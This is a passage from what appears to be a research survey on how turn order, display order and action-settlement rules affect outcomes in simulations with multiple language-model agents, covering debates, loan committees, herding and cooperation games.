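Whether an order effect appears can also depend on the measure. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for neutral summaries of 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, using all six possible orders of each set. The summaries were closer in meaning to whichever article came first, while the second and third articles did not differ from each other. Position explained about 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in similarity. Measures of shared wording and factual consistency showed no significant effect. If a simulation summarizes its message history before showing it to the agents, even a small bias toward whatever came first could affect what the agents do next.

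A program can also show a model two items in both orders and check whether its preference changes. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) did this with four judge models, each comparing 1,200 pairs of summaries. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24 to 53 per cent of pairs. A judge that chose at random would reverse its verdict in half of the pairs on average. A high reversal rate therefore shows that the verdicts are unreliable, but researchers also need to count which position wins to tell whether the judge favours the first item (primacy) or the second (recency).

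Another possible cause is the point at which a model has to state its judgement. Earlier research suggested that people can show primacy or recency depending on whether they update their beliefs as evidence arrives or only at the end. In *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* (2026), Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths found that this timing produces biases in many language models that run in the opposite direction from those in humans. They also found stronger positional biases in newer models than in their predecessors, so a better model won't necessarily make display order harmless.

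The schedule determines when an agent is asked to respond. An agent activated after every message responds repeatedly as the evidence comes in, whereas an agent activated once per step reads everything first. Two schedules could therefore show an agent the same messages in the same order and still produce different opinions. The order of evidence can also have a lasting effect by itself. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) compared language models with a Gaussian process, a statistical method for estimating an unknown function from data. The Gaussian process always reaches the same final estimate from the same observations, whatever their order, but the language models could reach different estimates when the order changed.

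Batra and colleagues provide the main evidence that position can matter very little. They moved an agent's own previous answer from after its peers' answers to before them, which shifted the model's preference by only 0.019 to 0.032 logits (a logit is a unit of log-odds). Relabelling a peer's answer as the agent's own, without changing its wording, shifted the preference by 0.749 to 1.302 logits, 39 to 45 times as much. However, they did not change the order of the peers' answers, which is what display order usually means in a simulation. A test of display order also has to keep every message attached to the right name, because misattribution could easily outweigh the effect of position.

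If the agent list is fixed, the same agent is listed first in every prompt. Even a weak bias toward the top of the list would then favour that agent at every step, and the effect could build up, much as the effect of a fixed acting order does in the older models.

### Settlement and server delay

The last route begins after the agents have replied. When a program runs agents concurrently, their replies arrive at different times. If the program applies each reply as it arrives, server speed partly determines the outcome. For example, if two agents try to claim the last seat, the agent whose reply arrives first gets it.

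When two agents edit the same text, the slower agent's change can replace the faster one's. *S-Bus* (2026) describes a race condition in which two agents read the same version of a record, each writes a valid change, and one change silently overwrites the other. If the program saves whatever arrives, the last change survives. A delay can therefore hurt an agent that is competing for a place but help one that is editing a shared document.

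Language models make such clashes more likely. *Position* (2026), a paper on concurrency in multi-agent systems, points out that a model usually takes orders of magnitude longer to choose an action than a program takes to carry it out. Other agents may change the world several times while the model is choosing, so its agent can respond to a situation that no longer exists. This is consistent with Concordia's warning about concurrent turns.

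The delays may also systematically favour some agents. Pan and colleagues explain that the model can answer for an agent only when that agent's data is in a graphics processor's memory. When the memory is full, existing systems typically remove the data of whichever agent has gone longest without a call, and that agent has to wait for its data to reload the next time it acts. If the first reply wins, agents that act rarely would tend to lose to agents that act often, and agents that reason at greater length would probably lose too. Pan and colleagues measured speed, not social outcomes, and no experiment has yet confirmed this bias. If it exists, averaging over many runs on the same server would not remove it.

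Software engineers have standard ways to prevent such clashes. According to *CoAgent* (2026), current multi-agent systems run one agent at a time, give each agent its own part of the shared data, or give each agent a copy and merge the copies at the end. The usual goal is serializability, which means that the result matches what the agents would have produced by acting one after another in some order.

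This guarantee is too weak for a simulation because it doesn't specify the order. In the example of the two agents that copy each other, either agent can act first under the guarantee, but the two orders lead to opposite results. The guarantee also rules out synchronous updating in that example, since no sequence of single moves makes the two agents swap. A tool that protects shared data can therefore change the schedule a researcher intended.

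A better approach is to settle all the actions together, as in the example of the wolves and sheep. In the influence–reaction model, which Jacques Ferber and Jean-Pierre Müller proposed in 1996, agents produce influences, which are attempts to change the world, and the environment produces a single reaction to all of them. The order of replies then doesn't matter as long as the reaction doesn't depend on it, but someone still has to choose a rule for settling the actions.

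### An audit of five settlement rules

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared five such rules in *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments*. In their system, all agents see the same snapshot of a grid, and each proposes a move to a neighbouring cell. An agent may enter an occupied cell only if the occupant is moving out, and two agents may not swap places.

Under joint rejection, no agent enters a cell that more than one agent has proposed to enter. Under the sequential rule, the program carries out the proposals one by one and updates the grid after each. Under the other three, the program considers all proposals together and picks a winner by fixed identity number, by a random ticket drawn before it checks arrival order, or by a priority ranking that rotates every step.

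The researchers first tested whether the order of the proposals mattered. They built eight situations with six agents each and ran all 720 possible orders under each of five rules, for a total of 28,800 trials. With priorities held fixed, the order never changed the final positions under the four joint rules. The sequential rule produced four different outcomes when agents competed for a cell and six when they formed a chain.

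Suppose six agents stand in a line, each wants to step forward, and only the cell in front of the leader is free. Under a joint rule, all six can move together. Under the sequential rule, the second agent can move only if the program has already moved the leader, the third only if it has already moved the second, and so on. Between one and six agents move, depending on the order. If the order is random, the average is 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24 + 1/120 + 1/720, or about 1.7 agents.

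In a separate benchmark of 2,160 episodes, agents had 24 steps to reach their goals. The table shows the results for the largest groups in the standard layouts. Each figure is based on 24 episodes.

| Settlement rule | Six agents at a doorway: share at goal | Four agents visiting a shared hub: share at goal | Six agents in a chain: average steps to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint rejection | 31.25% | 0% | 3.17 |
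| Sequential | 89.58% | 100% | 5.21 |
| Fixed identity number | 91.67% | 100% | 3.17 |
| Random tickets | 90.28% | 100% | 3.17 |
| Rotating priority | 88.89% | 100% | 3.17 |

Joint rejection passed the order test perfectly, but fewer than a third of the agents got through the doorway under it. Random tickets raised that share by 59.03 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 50.00 to 68.06. When two agents try to enter the same cell, joint rejection keeps both where they are, and they may try the same move again in the next step. Under this rule, 68.75 per cent of agents failed to move at least eight times in a row, compared with 4.17 to 8.33 per cent under the other rules. In a social simulation, a researcher could mistake this gridlock for a failure to cooperate.

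The three priority rules performed about equally well here, but they differ in fairness. Fixed identity numbers can give the same agent an advantage in every clash, whereas random tickets give each contender an equal chance. In 1,000 draws among four contenders, the tickets produced 254, 273, 224 and 249 wins. None of the rules always allowed as many moves as possible. Across 120 random situations, the best possible settlements allowed 495 moves in total, while random tickets allowed 488, joint rejection 465 and the sequential rule 451.

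Checking each action separately is not enough either. Chen and colleagues had four agents request an object with room for one, two, three or four users, in every possible order. An older version of their program checked each request against the same snapshot and overbooked the object in all 72 cases where requests exceeded capacity. Joint rejection and the sequential rule never overbooked it, but joint rejection admitted nobody in those cases.

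The audit doesn't show how much settlement matters for language model agents. The benchmark agents followed scripts that took the shortest path, and they could not negotiate, wait politely or choose a different route. Chen and colleagues also reconstructed 971 of the 1,080 steps in 30 archived simulations with language model agents. These steps contained 5,379 proposals but only 150 moves, and no two valid moves competed for the same cell, so all five rules gave identical positions. In a later pilot with a bottleneck, two agents did compete for a cell in one step, but a server error ended the run before any agent could have reached the goal.

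Settlement probably matters little in simulations that consist mostly of talk and more in those with scarce goods, jobs or space. Researchers can check this by counting how often valid actions clash in their logs. The audit's order test covered only positions, so memories or relationships could depend on order.

### Telling acting order and display order apart

In an ordinary sequential debate, whoever speaks first also appears first in the transcript. The 21-point gap that Xu and colleagues found could therefore come from acting order, display order or both. They draw this distinction when comparing their experiment with that of Zhang and colleagues, who reordered answers that agents had already written independently.

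A two-by-two design separates the effect of turn order from the effect of message order in the prompts. The researcher varies whether an agent acts first or last and, independently, whether the prompts list its message first or last. Each letter below stands for that agent's influence on the final decision.

| | Message listed first | Message listed last |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts first | a | b |
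| Agent acts last | c | d |

The average effect of acting first is ½[(a − c) + (b − d)], and the average effect of being listed first is ½[(a − b) + (c − d)]. The two add up to a − d, which is the difference measured in an ordinary debate whose transcript follows speaking order. If being listed first lowered the strong model's result by 5 points, as it might under a recency bias, acting first would have to raise it by 26 points to produce the observed 21-point difference. If being listed first raised the result by 5 points, acting first would have to raise it by only 16. The difference (a − b) − (c − d) shows whether the effect of display order depends on when the agent acted.

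The design needs at least three agents or more than one round, because the second speaker in an opening round has only one message to read. Every message should carry its author's name and turn number in all four conditions, so that a reply still makes sense when it appears above the message it answers. The program should also use the same settlement rule throughout, and wait for each reply before it calls the next agent so that server delay can't change the acting order.

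The effect of acting first would still combine having less information with being able to frame the discussion. A researcher could separate the two by adding a condition in which the first speaker privately learns the others' preferences before speaking, so that it no longer lacks that information but can still frame the discussion.

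## Does speaking order change what a group of agents decides?

In the debates run by Xu and colleagues, speaking order changed who won the argument far more than it changed the group's accuracy. The questions had correct answers, so the agents could return to the right answer whoever spoke first. Speaking order can matter far more in decisions that rest more on judgement, such as whether to approve a loan.

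### Four roles in 24 orders

In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) had four agents judge loan applications. All four used the same language model, but their prompts gave them different roles: consumer advocate, data scientist, regulator and risk manager. They spoke in turn, each after reading the application and everything the earlier agents had written, and the last agent made the binding decision. The 5,760 synthetic applications covered every combination of 12 names, five credit scores, four visa statuses, three incomes, four ages and two loan sizes.

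Four agents can speak in 24 orders. The researchers tested all 24 with two Llama models, one with 3 billion parameters (a rough measure of size) and one with 70 billion. They tested eight orders with Qwen 2.5, which has 72 billion. The table shows the approval rates from the paper's appendix.

| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate | Range (points) | Standard deviation (points) |
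|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% | 59.0 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% | 21.7 | 6.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% | 21.5 | 8.4 |

Random variation in the models' replies can't explain ranges this wide. If that variation were independent from one application to the next, the results of 24 runs with the same order would typically span only about 2 points.

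The main text of the paper gives narrower ranges than the appendix, from 67 to above 95 per cent for the small Llama model and 14 points for the large one, but the same passage also cites the appendix's figures of 59 and "21+" points. The narrower range for the small model is wrong. A standard deviation can't be much more than half the range, so rates between 67 and 98 per cent could not produce one above about 16 points, and the table gives 19.0. This check doesn't settle the large model's range, but 21.7 points is the safer figure because the appendix gives the same minimum and maximum twice. The main text also lists a fourth model, Mistral 7B, but the results cover only three.

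Approval rates varied widely with which role spoke first, and were lowest when the risk manager opened and highest when the data scientist did. With the small model, approval rates were about 85 to 95 per cent for most orders that opened with the data scientist or the consumer advocate, and 60 to 80 per cent for most that opened with the risk manager or the regulator. The wording of earlier messages also affected decisions. When an earlier agent hedged, for example with "slightly elevated but acceptable", denials rose by 23 per cent compared with neutral wording of the same data.

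A role that speaks first cannot also speak last and make the binding decision. A cleaner test of speaking first would compare only orders that end with the same role. The design contains the data for this, since each role comes last in six orders, two for each possible opening role.

### Near-total agreement

With the small model, the agents agreed with each other about 90 per cent of the time and corrected about 20 per cent of errors. With the large models, they agreed more than 99.9 per cent of the time and corrected less than 0.1 per cent. Agents that almost never disagree can rarely correct each other, so the low correction rate adds no evidence beyond the high agreement rate.

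If the last agent almost always repeats the first agent's decision, the group's approval rate is almost exactly the first agent's own rate, and the first agent has read only the application. The 24 orders should then produce only about four different approval rates, one for each opening role. The 21.7-point range would be the gap between the strictest and the most lenient role judging alone.

However, Bajaj and colleagues write that the roles' approval rates are much closer together when each role judges alone. For the large models, this is hard to reconcile with 99.9 per cent agreement. If the agreement figure is right, the discussion adds almost nothing, and the speaking order just determines whose solo judgement the others repeat.

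### When should an agent ignore its own evidence?

Bajaj and colleagues call this pattern an information cascade, a concept economists developed in the early 1990s. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a situation where an agent does best to ignore its private information. This happens when earlier agents' choices outweigh anything that information could add.

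Suppose half of all loan applicants would repay, and each agent privately receives a clue that is right two times out of three. A favourable clue doubles the odds that the applicant would repay, and an unfavourable one halves them. Ann goes first, gets a favourable clue and approves. Bob sees Ann's decision but not her clue. If his own clue is favourable, he approves. If it is unfavourable, the two clues cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose Bob also approves.

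Carol can infer that Ann's clue was favourable, which makes the odds of repayment 2 to 1. Bob's approval is weaker evidence, because it may have come from the coin. After Ann's approval, Bob approves with probability 5/6 if the applicant would repay and 2/3 if not, so his approval multiplies the odds by only 5/4, to 2.5 to 1. If Carol's own clue is unfavourable, it halves the odds to 1.25 to 1, which is still a 56 per cent chance of repayment. Carol should therefore approve whatever her clue is. The next agent learns nothing from her approval and faces the same choice, so everyone after Carol approves too.

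This is rational for each agent but wasteful for the group. In this example, the first two agents lock the queue onto the right answer with probability 5/9 and onto the wrong one with probability 2/9. Otherwise they disagree, their choices cancel out, and the third agent decides as if it were first. A long queue therefore ends up right with probability 5/7, or 71 per cent, hardly better than the 67 per cent for a single agent. Three agents who vote without seeing each other's choices do better, at 74 per cent.

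The loan experiment differs from this model because all four agents read the same application, so none had private clues, and because they passed on their reasoning along with their decisions. In the model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, agents who can see their predecessors' clues as well as their choices eventually settle on the right answer. Copies of one language model tend to make the same mistakes, so an earlier copy's decision should count for less than an independent opinion. The agents in the loan experiment therefore had less reason than Carol to follow their predecessors, and their agreement looks more like deference than a rational cascade.

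*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) measured how nine language models weigh private clues against other agents' choices. Each model received one clue and the decisions of one to three advisers. The prompt described the clue and each decision as equally accurate, so an ideal reasoner would give each a weight of 1. At an accuracy of 66.7 or 70 per cent, the models gave both the clue and the decisions too little weight. At 55 per cent, they gave the advisers' decisions a weight above 1.55 and their own clue 0.81.

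With those weights, a single adviser outweighs a contrary private clue, though the two should count equally. In a queue of such agents, later agents would tend to copy the first agent's choice, and the copying would start one step earlier than in the example with Ann, Bob and Carol. But the prompt supplied the advisers' decisions, so the experiment did not test whether a real queue behaves this way.

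Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025) prove in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models* that a sequence of language model agents will all make the same decision after a finite time. In their design, the language model only interprets the text, and a separate Bayesian calculation chooses the action. The proof depends on that calculation, so it doesn't establish that language models would herd in this way if they chose the actions themselves.

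### Do larger models follow earlier speakers more?

Bajaj and colleagues argue that speaking order affects larger models more, because these models write more persuasive arguments and defer more readily to each other. The study's agreement rates support this claim, but its approval rates are evidence against it. The smallest model's approval rates had by far the widest range, at 59 points, compared with less than 22 for the two large models.

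The two findings are compatible because the range of approval rates across orders also depends on how much the roles differ to begin with. If a large model's risk manager and data scientist judge most applications alike, approval rates will vary little between orders even if every later agent copies the first. A small model may play its roles in a more extreme way, which would produce a wide range even if later agents used some independent judgement. Whether larger models are more affected by order therefore depends on whether we measure how much agents defer to each other within a discussion or how much reordering changes the final result. The evidence for a trend in either measure is thin, since only three models were tested, one of them in eight orders.

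*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested more models and found that the more capable ones herd less. The researchers adapted a well-known experiment in which people chose songs after seeing how often others had downloaded them. Agents acted one at a time. Each picked four of 48 unfamiliar song titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. For each of 13 models, eight separate populations of 720 agents saw earlier recommendation counts beside titles in random order, and eight more saw the titles ranked by count. Another 1,440 agents chose without seeing any counts.

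When the titles were ranked, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to the independent agents did, for all 13 models. The same was true for 12 of the 13 when titles were in random order, so display order alone does not explain the influence of early choices. Populations of models that scored higher on a general capability index departed less from independent judgement. The rank correlation between capability and departure was −0.85 with ranked titles and −0.55 with random ones, though the second fell just short of statistical significance.

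These agents saw only counts, whereas the agents in the loan experiment read full arguments. More capable models may be better at resisting a popularity count and still be persuaded by a well-written argument, but no experiment has yet compared counts and arguments on the same task. Greater capability also did not guarantee recovery from a bad start. In the original experiment with people, popularity moved closer to the songs' independent appeal over time in 15 of 16 populations. With ranked titles, the average change among the language model populations was close to zero. Hashemi and colleagues caution that the comparison is rough because the human participants listened to music and the agents read lyrics.

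### Does voting in parallel remove the problem?

Bajaj and colleagues also ran a parallel version, in which the four agents judged each application without seeing each other's views and a fifth model call, the judge, combined their opinions. They report that this eliminated the variation between orders. That is largely true by construction, since agents that can't see each other have no speaking order to vary. The only remaining order is that of the four opinions in the judge's prompt, and the experiment could not have detected any effect of it because each model had just one parallel condition.

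Under parallel voting, the small model also largely stopped distinguishing between applicants with low and high credit scores. It approved 98.3 per cent of all applications and about 95 per cent of those with low scores. In the sequential version, it had approved 73 per cent of low-score and 88 per cent of high-score applicants. The large Llama model still distinguished between applicants under parallel voting, and its approval rate rose from 75 to 90 per cent across the credit tiers.

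Bajaj and colleagues attribute the small model's leniency to the judge, which tended to approve when opinions were split. The comparison therefore changes both whether agents see each other's views and who makes the final decision. Counting the four votes with ordinary code would have isolated the effect of visibility, though it would need a rule for ties.

### Putting the correct answers last

Zhang and colleagues ran debates that mostly test display order. They arranged the list of answers in four ways: correct answers first ("truth first"), correct answers last ("truth last"), a fixed order and a random order. According to the abstract, truth last raised performance by up to 22 per cent. The full results include a larger gain, from 65.2 to 89.6 per cent on geometry questions with a 7-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1.

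The random condition shuffled both the order in which agents spoke and the order in which they saw each other's answers, so it can't separate their effects. Speaking order probably contributed little, because the agents exchanged answers simultaneously.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the fixed and random orders over 20 repetitions, but the truth-last results show that position still mattered. Under a fixed order, the agents that happen to be right speak at different positions from one question to the next, so the advantage of speaking late averages out, as it does under shuffling. Comparing average accuracy between the two orders can therefore miss a strong position effect. The agents' final answers agreed less under the random order, so measuring consensus instead of accuracy could have led to a different conclusion from the same debates.

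Truth last also requires knowing the correct answer before the debate starts, so it shows how much position can matter but is not usable in practice. As a substitute, Zhang and colleagues scheduled the agent whose answer had the most support from the others to speak last. On logic puzzles, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 41.2 to 50.0 per cent, but taking the most common answer from several independent attempts, with no debate, scored 54.0 per cent. In an opinion simulation, the same rule would give the majority's view the most influential place in every prompt and could produce a consensus that the agents would not otherwise have reached.

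### Choosing who speaks next

Some systems let the order depend on the discussion. Zargari Marandi (2026), in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, compared four rules in debates where three agents forecast how a news event would affect American inflation. Each rule ran on the same 20 events with five random seeds, and each debate lasted two rounds. The consensus score is the share of the initial variance between forecasts that had disappeared by the second round, with negative values set to zero.

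| Rule | Consensus score | Turns that took a stance on a named agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agents see earlier messages from the current round only | 0.434 | 32.0% |
| Agents see messages from the previous round only | 0.359 | 28.2% |
| As above, but a judge ranks the agents, favours the best for early turns and silences the worst | 0.647 | 25.6% |
| Agents see no messages from others | 0.325 | Not possible |

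The first two rules come closest to a comparison of sequential and synchronous updating, and neither measure differed significantly between them. Neither rule produced significantly more consensus than no interaction. The judge-ranked rule scored significantly higher than all the others, but turn order is unlikely to be the reason. Under that rule, agents in the second and final round saw only messages from the first, so the order in which they spoke made no difference.

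Silencing an agent is a more likely cause, because it can raise the score without any agent changing its forecast. Suppose the three forecasts are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 per cent. If the judge silences the agent that said 0.9 and the other two repeat their forecasts, the variance drops almost to zero and the consensus score is above 0.97. Unless the program carried the silenced agent's forecast forward, some of the reported consensus probably came from counting fewer agents.

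In *Interruptible Multi-Agent Debate*, Kimura, Fukuda and colleagues (2026) let agents bid for the next turn by rating how urgently they needed to speak. Three copies of Llama 3.1 8B discussed 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and their initial answers to each question were the same under every turn-taking rule. In another version, agents revealed their messages one sentence at a time and others could interrupt.

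| Starting answers | Fixed order | Most urgent agent speaks next | Urgency with interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two wrong, one right | 37.2% correct | 43.7% correct | 49.5% correct |
| One wrong, two right | 68.7% correct | 73.8% correct | 79.2% correct |

In the fixed order, an agent with a wrong answer always spoke first, so the low scores may reflect who opened the debate rather than the fixed order itself. When two agents started with the right answer, their average accuracy fell from 100 to about 60 per cent early in the fixed-order debates, then partly recovered. Rotating the agents' places in the order would show how much the opening speaker affected the scores.

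When two of the three agents began with the right answer, a vote before the debate would have been correct every time, so all three rules made the group less accurate. Kimura and colleagues chose questions on which the model gave both right and wrong answers in repeated attempts, so these agents were probably easier to sway than on a typical question.

Small changes unrelated to speaking order can also alter a group's decision. *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (2026) studied committees of five language model agents over repeated rounds of discussion. Rewording the scenario without changing its meaning could lead a committee to a different final decision, even on a system where exact reruns gave identical results. So if a researcher runs each speaking order only once and the decisions differ, the order may have had no more effect than a change of wording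 would have.

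## Do cooperation findings survive a change of turn order?

The rules of a game specify what each player knows when it chooses, so a new turn order can change the game itself, whereas a committee can discuss the same loan in any order. If the second player in a prisoner's dilemma sees the first player's move, the players may have good strategic reasons to cooperate more or less than they would if the move were hidden.

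With the payoffs given earlier, suppose the first player expects the second to match its move with probability p and otherwise to defect. Cooperating earns the first player 3p on average. Defecting earns it 1, because the second player then defects either way. Even a selfish first player should therefore cooperate if p is above 1/3. When both choose at once, neither can respond to the other's move, so a selfish player does better by defecting.

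If agents cooperate more when they take turns, that can be a real result about sequential games. It becomes a scheduling artifact if a researcher presents it as a result about people who choose without seeing each other's moves.

### Recovering from a mistake

The schedule can also change how much players cooperate, even when their strategies stay the same. Suppose two tit-for-tat players cooperate until player 1 defects by mistake. If both choose at once, they then take turns defecting, as in the earlier example, and cooperation falls to 50 per cent. If they strictly alternate, player 2 copies the defection, player 1 copies player 2, and both defect from then on.

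Strict alternation always has this effect because the player who made the mistake never moves again before the other responds. If the program drew the next player at random, player 1 would move again half the time, copy player 2's last cooperation and restore mutual cooperation.

Under alternation, a second mistake can repair the damage, because one accidental cooperation brings both players back to cooperating. Average cooperation therefore differs less between the two turn orders than the example suggests. If each move goes wrong with probability ε, the kth move in a chain where each move copies the one before is cooperative with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^k. The chain grows by one move per round under simultaneous choice and by two under alternation. If ε is 1 per cent, average cooperation over ten rounds is 94.8 per cent under simultaneous choice and 90.7 per cent under alternation. In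 very long games, both averages approach 50 per cent.

The table shows what follows the same single mistake under tit for tat and three other strategies, as defined in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026). Both players follow the same strategy and make no further mistakes.

| Strategy | Both choose at once | Players alternate |
|---|---|---|
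| Tit for tat: copy the other's last move | 50% cooperation | No cooperation |
| Generous tit for tat: the same, but forgive 10% of defections | Nine more defections on average, then full cooperation | Nine more defections on average, then full cooperation |
| Win-stay, lose-shift: cooperate if both players' last moves matched, otherwise defect | One round of mutual defection, then full cooperation | Two defections for every cooperation |
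| Grim trigger: defect forever once the other has defected | No cooperation after one more mixed round | No cooperation |

The schedule matters most for win-stay, lose-shift, which recovers quickly under simultaneous choice but never under alternation. It hardly matters for players that forgive some defections at random or for players that never forgive.

Language models have behaved like more than one of these strategies. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 always defected after another agent had defected once, much like grim trigger. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained a classifier to recognize four standard strategies and applied it to ten-round games between language model agents. Among the games it labelled with over 90 per cent confidence, GPT-4o's most common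 label was win-stay, lose-shift, at 34.1 per cent.

If that label is right, many GPT-4o agents would cooperate much less under alternation. But the label is uncertain, because tit for tat, unconditional cooperation and win-stay-lose-shift all produce the same moves until a player defects.

### When actions change the environment

Earlier theoretical work found similar levels of cooperation under simultaneous and alternating moves when the payoffs stayed fixed. *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions* (Sun, Su and Wang, 2025) studied what happens when the players' actions change the payoffs, as when herders overgraze a shared pasture.

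In their model, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2 when the environment is in a good state or 1.5 when it is in a poor one. Mutual cooperation leads to the good state and mutual defection to the poor one. If one player cooperates and the other defects, the chance of a good state can depend on which move came last. Each strategy responds to the current state and to both players' last moves. Strategies evolve in a population of 50 players, who tend to copy others with higher payoffs.

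Both kinds of game in the comparison had the same average chance of reaching the good state after one player cooperated and the other defected. Alternation generally lowered cooperation, except when a defection after a cooperation always led to the poor state and a cooperation after a defection had only a low or moderate chance of leading to the good one. The paper's cooperation rates of 48, 28 and 13 per cent do not measure the effect of alternation, because they compare alternating games in changing and fixed environments.

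Sun and colleagues suggest that players who choose simultaneously face the same damaged environment afterwards, whereas under alternation a defector can leave more of the damage to its partner. They also mention mistrust and hesitation, but the simulations can't test that explanation because the players in the model cooperate with set probabilities.

The paper's conditions for stable cooperation also limit how forgiving players can be under alternation. If cooperating means giving up c to provide the other player with a fixed benefit b, tit-for-tat players can forgive up to a share 1 − c/b of defections before exploiting them becomes profitable. With c = 1 and b = 2, the limit is half of all defections, well above the 10 per cent in the table.

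The model covers two players who strictly take turns, and doesn't predict what happens in larger groups or under random order. But it suggests that timing is a bigger concern in a shared fishery, where today's catch affects tomorrow's stock, than in a prisoner's dilemma with fixed payoffs.

### Studies with simultaneous choice

Few researchers appear to have run the same game with language models under both simultaneous and sequential choice. Most of the studies here use one schedule throughout and vary something else.

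In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), the prompt tells the agent that it and the other player choose simultaneously in each of 100 rounds. A sequential rerun would have to change the prompt too, or it would misinform the agents about the game. A control condition could use the new wording but still hide the other player's current move, which would separate the effect of the wording from the effect of seeing that move.

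Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, ran 320 games in which agents chose simultaneously, in each period, between attacking and doing nothing. A game ended after any period with an attack. With two agents, 65 per cent of games ended in war. The share rose to 81.3 per cent with three agents and to 100 per cent when two agents knew how many periods remained. It fell to 42.5 per cent when two agents could exchange messages.

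These rates could change considerably if agents took turns and the game stopped at the first attack. An agent does best when it attacks and the other does nothing. The agent that moved first could secure this outcome by attacking, whereas an agent that attacks under simultaneous choice risks a mutual attack. Nearly half of the wars in the basic version involved attacks by both sides, which could not happen if the first attack ended the game.

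*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) is an obvious candidate for a test of timing, given the 1990s dispute over cooperation on a grid. The study placed 625 agents on a lattice, where each played the prisoner's dilemma with about four neighbours. In every round, each agent saw its neighbours' previous choices and payoffs, so the update was synchronous, and the researchers did not vary this timing. They compared nine language models and found markedly different levels of cooperation. They then used the Llama 4 model that best matched the human data to test other networks and to mix in agents that chose at random.

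The study's schedule suits its purpose, which was to reproduce an experiment where people also played in rounds. On the lattice, the Llama 4 agents cooperated 29.1 per cent of the time and the human participants 36.8 per cent. An asynchronous version would not match the human experiment, but it would show whether the result extends to networks where people act at different times. The agents' choices depended on how many neighbours had just cooperated, so showing some agents more recent choices could plausibly change the outcome.

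Even when agents choose simultaneously, their labels may affect how they play. In the prisoner's dilemmas of Huynh and colleagues, both agents chose based on the same history, but "Agent 1" was more likely than "Agent 2" to follow an always-defect strategy. The researchers suspect that language models treat the agent named first as having higher status or the first move. Swapping only the labels would test this.

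Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, reshuffled the agents' identifiers in every round of a public goods game as a precaution against lasting effects of this kind. Seven agents first chose whether to join a group that allowed rewards and punishments, then contributed, and those who had joined could then reward or punish each other. The order of these stages is part of the mechanism under study, because agents can't punish free riders before they know who contributed. A robustness test should therefore keep the stages in order and vary only the order of agents within them.

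### The fishing commons

Timing gets more attention in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which presents GovSim, a simulation of shared resources. In its best-known scenario, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month the agents choose their catches and then talk, and then the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. From a full lake, they can take 50 tons in total without reducing next month's stock. The stock collapses if it falls below 5 tons, and a run succeeds if the lake survives for 12 months. GovSim also includes equivalent scenarios about a pasture and a polluted river. The best model, GPT-4o, succeeded in 53.3 per cent of runs across all three scenarios.

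The agents submit their catches privately, and the program then carries them out together. Piatti and colleagues chose this method to prevent bias from the order of harvesting. If the agents ask for more fish than the lake holds, the program hands out each unit at random until none are left.

This settlement rule affects how equal the agents' catches look. The equality score is 100 per cent when every agent catches the same total. If all five agents ask for 30 tons from a full lake, random allocation gives each about 20 tons, and chance differences lower the expected score to about 90 per cent. If they made the same requests but fished one after another, they would catch 30, 30, 30, 10 and 0 tons, for a score of 68 per cent.

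Several models that exhausted the resource in the first month, including Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Haiku, scored about 91 per cent. The random allocation alone would produce a similar score, so these scores may be weak evidence of whether the agents tried to be fair.

If agents harvested one at a time, the lake's stock could be more or less likely to survive. Agents that could see the remaining stock might hold back after others had taken too much, but those that went first might take more before anyone else could. Piatti and colleagues didn't vary the harvest rule, so their results can't show which effect is stronger.

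The discussion after each harvest is scheduled differently. Each speaker names the next, so the models' replies largely determine the speaking order. This matters because the discussion seems to drive much of the cooperation. Agents overused the resource by 22 per cent more when they could not talk, and 54 per cent of messages in the discussions were negotiation. An early speaker could propose a catch limit that the others then accept. Randomly choosing the first speaker would show whether the agreed limit depends on which agent opens the discussion.

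Researchers who reuse a simulation often keep its schedule. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used GovSim to study how relationships between agents affect cooperation, with groups of three and five and several network shapes. It kept GovSim's simultaneous harvests and free discussion. When several studies share a schedule, their agreement adds no evidence that the result would hold under a different one.

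### Hidden and overheard contributions

*Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison. In its public goods games, four GPT-4o-mini agents each had 20 dollars, and the game multiplied the common pot by 1.6. Players told a moderator their contribution in a separate room. Alice always went first, and Bob, Casey and David each waited for the previous player to return.

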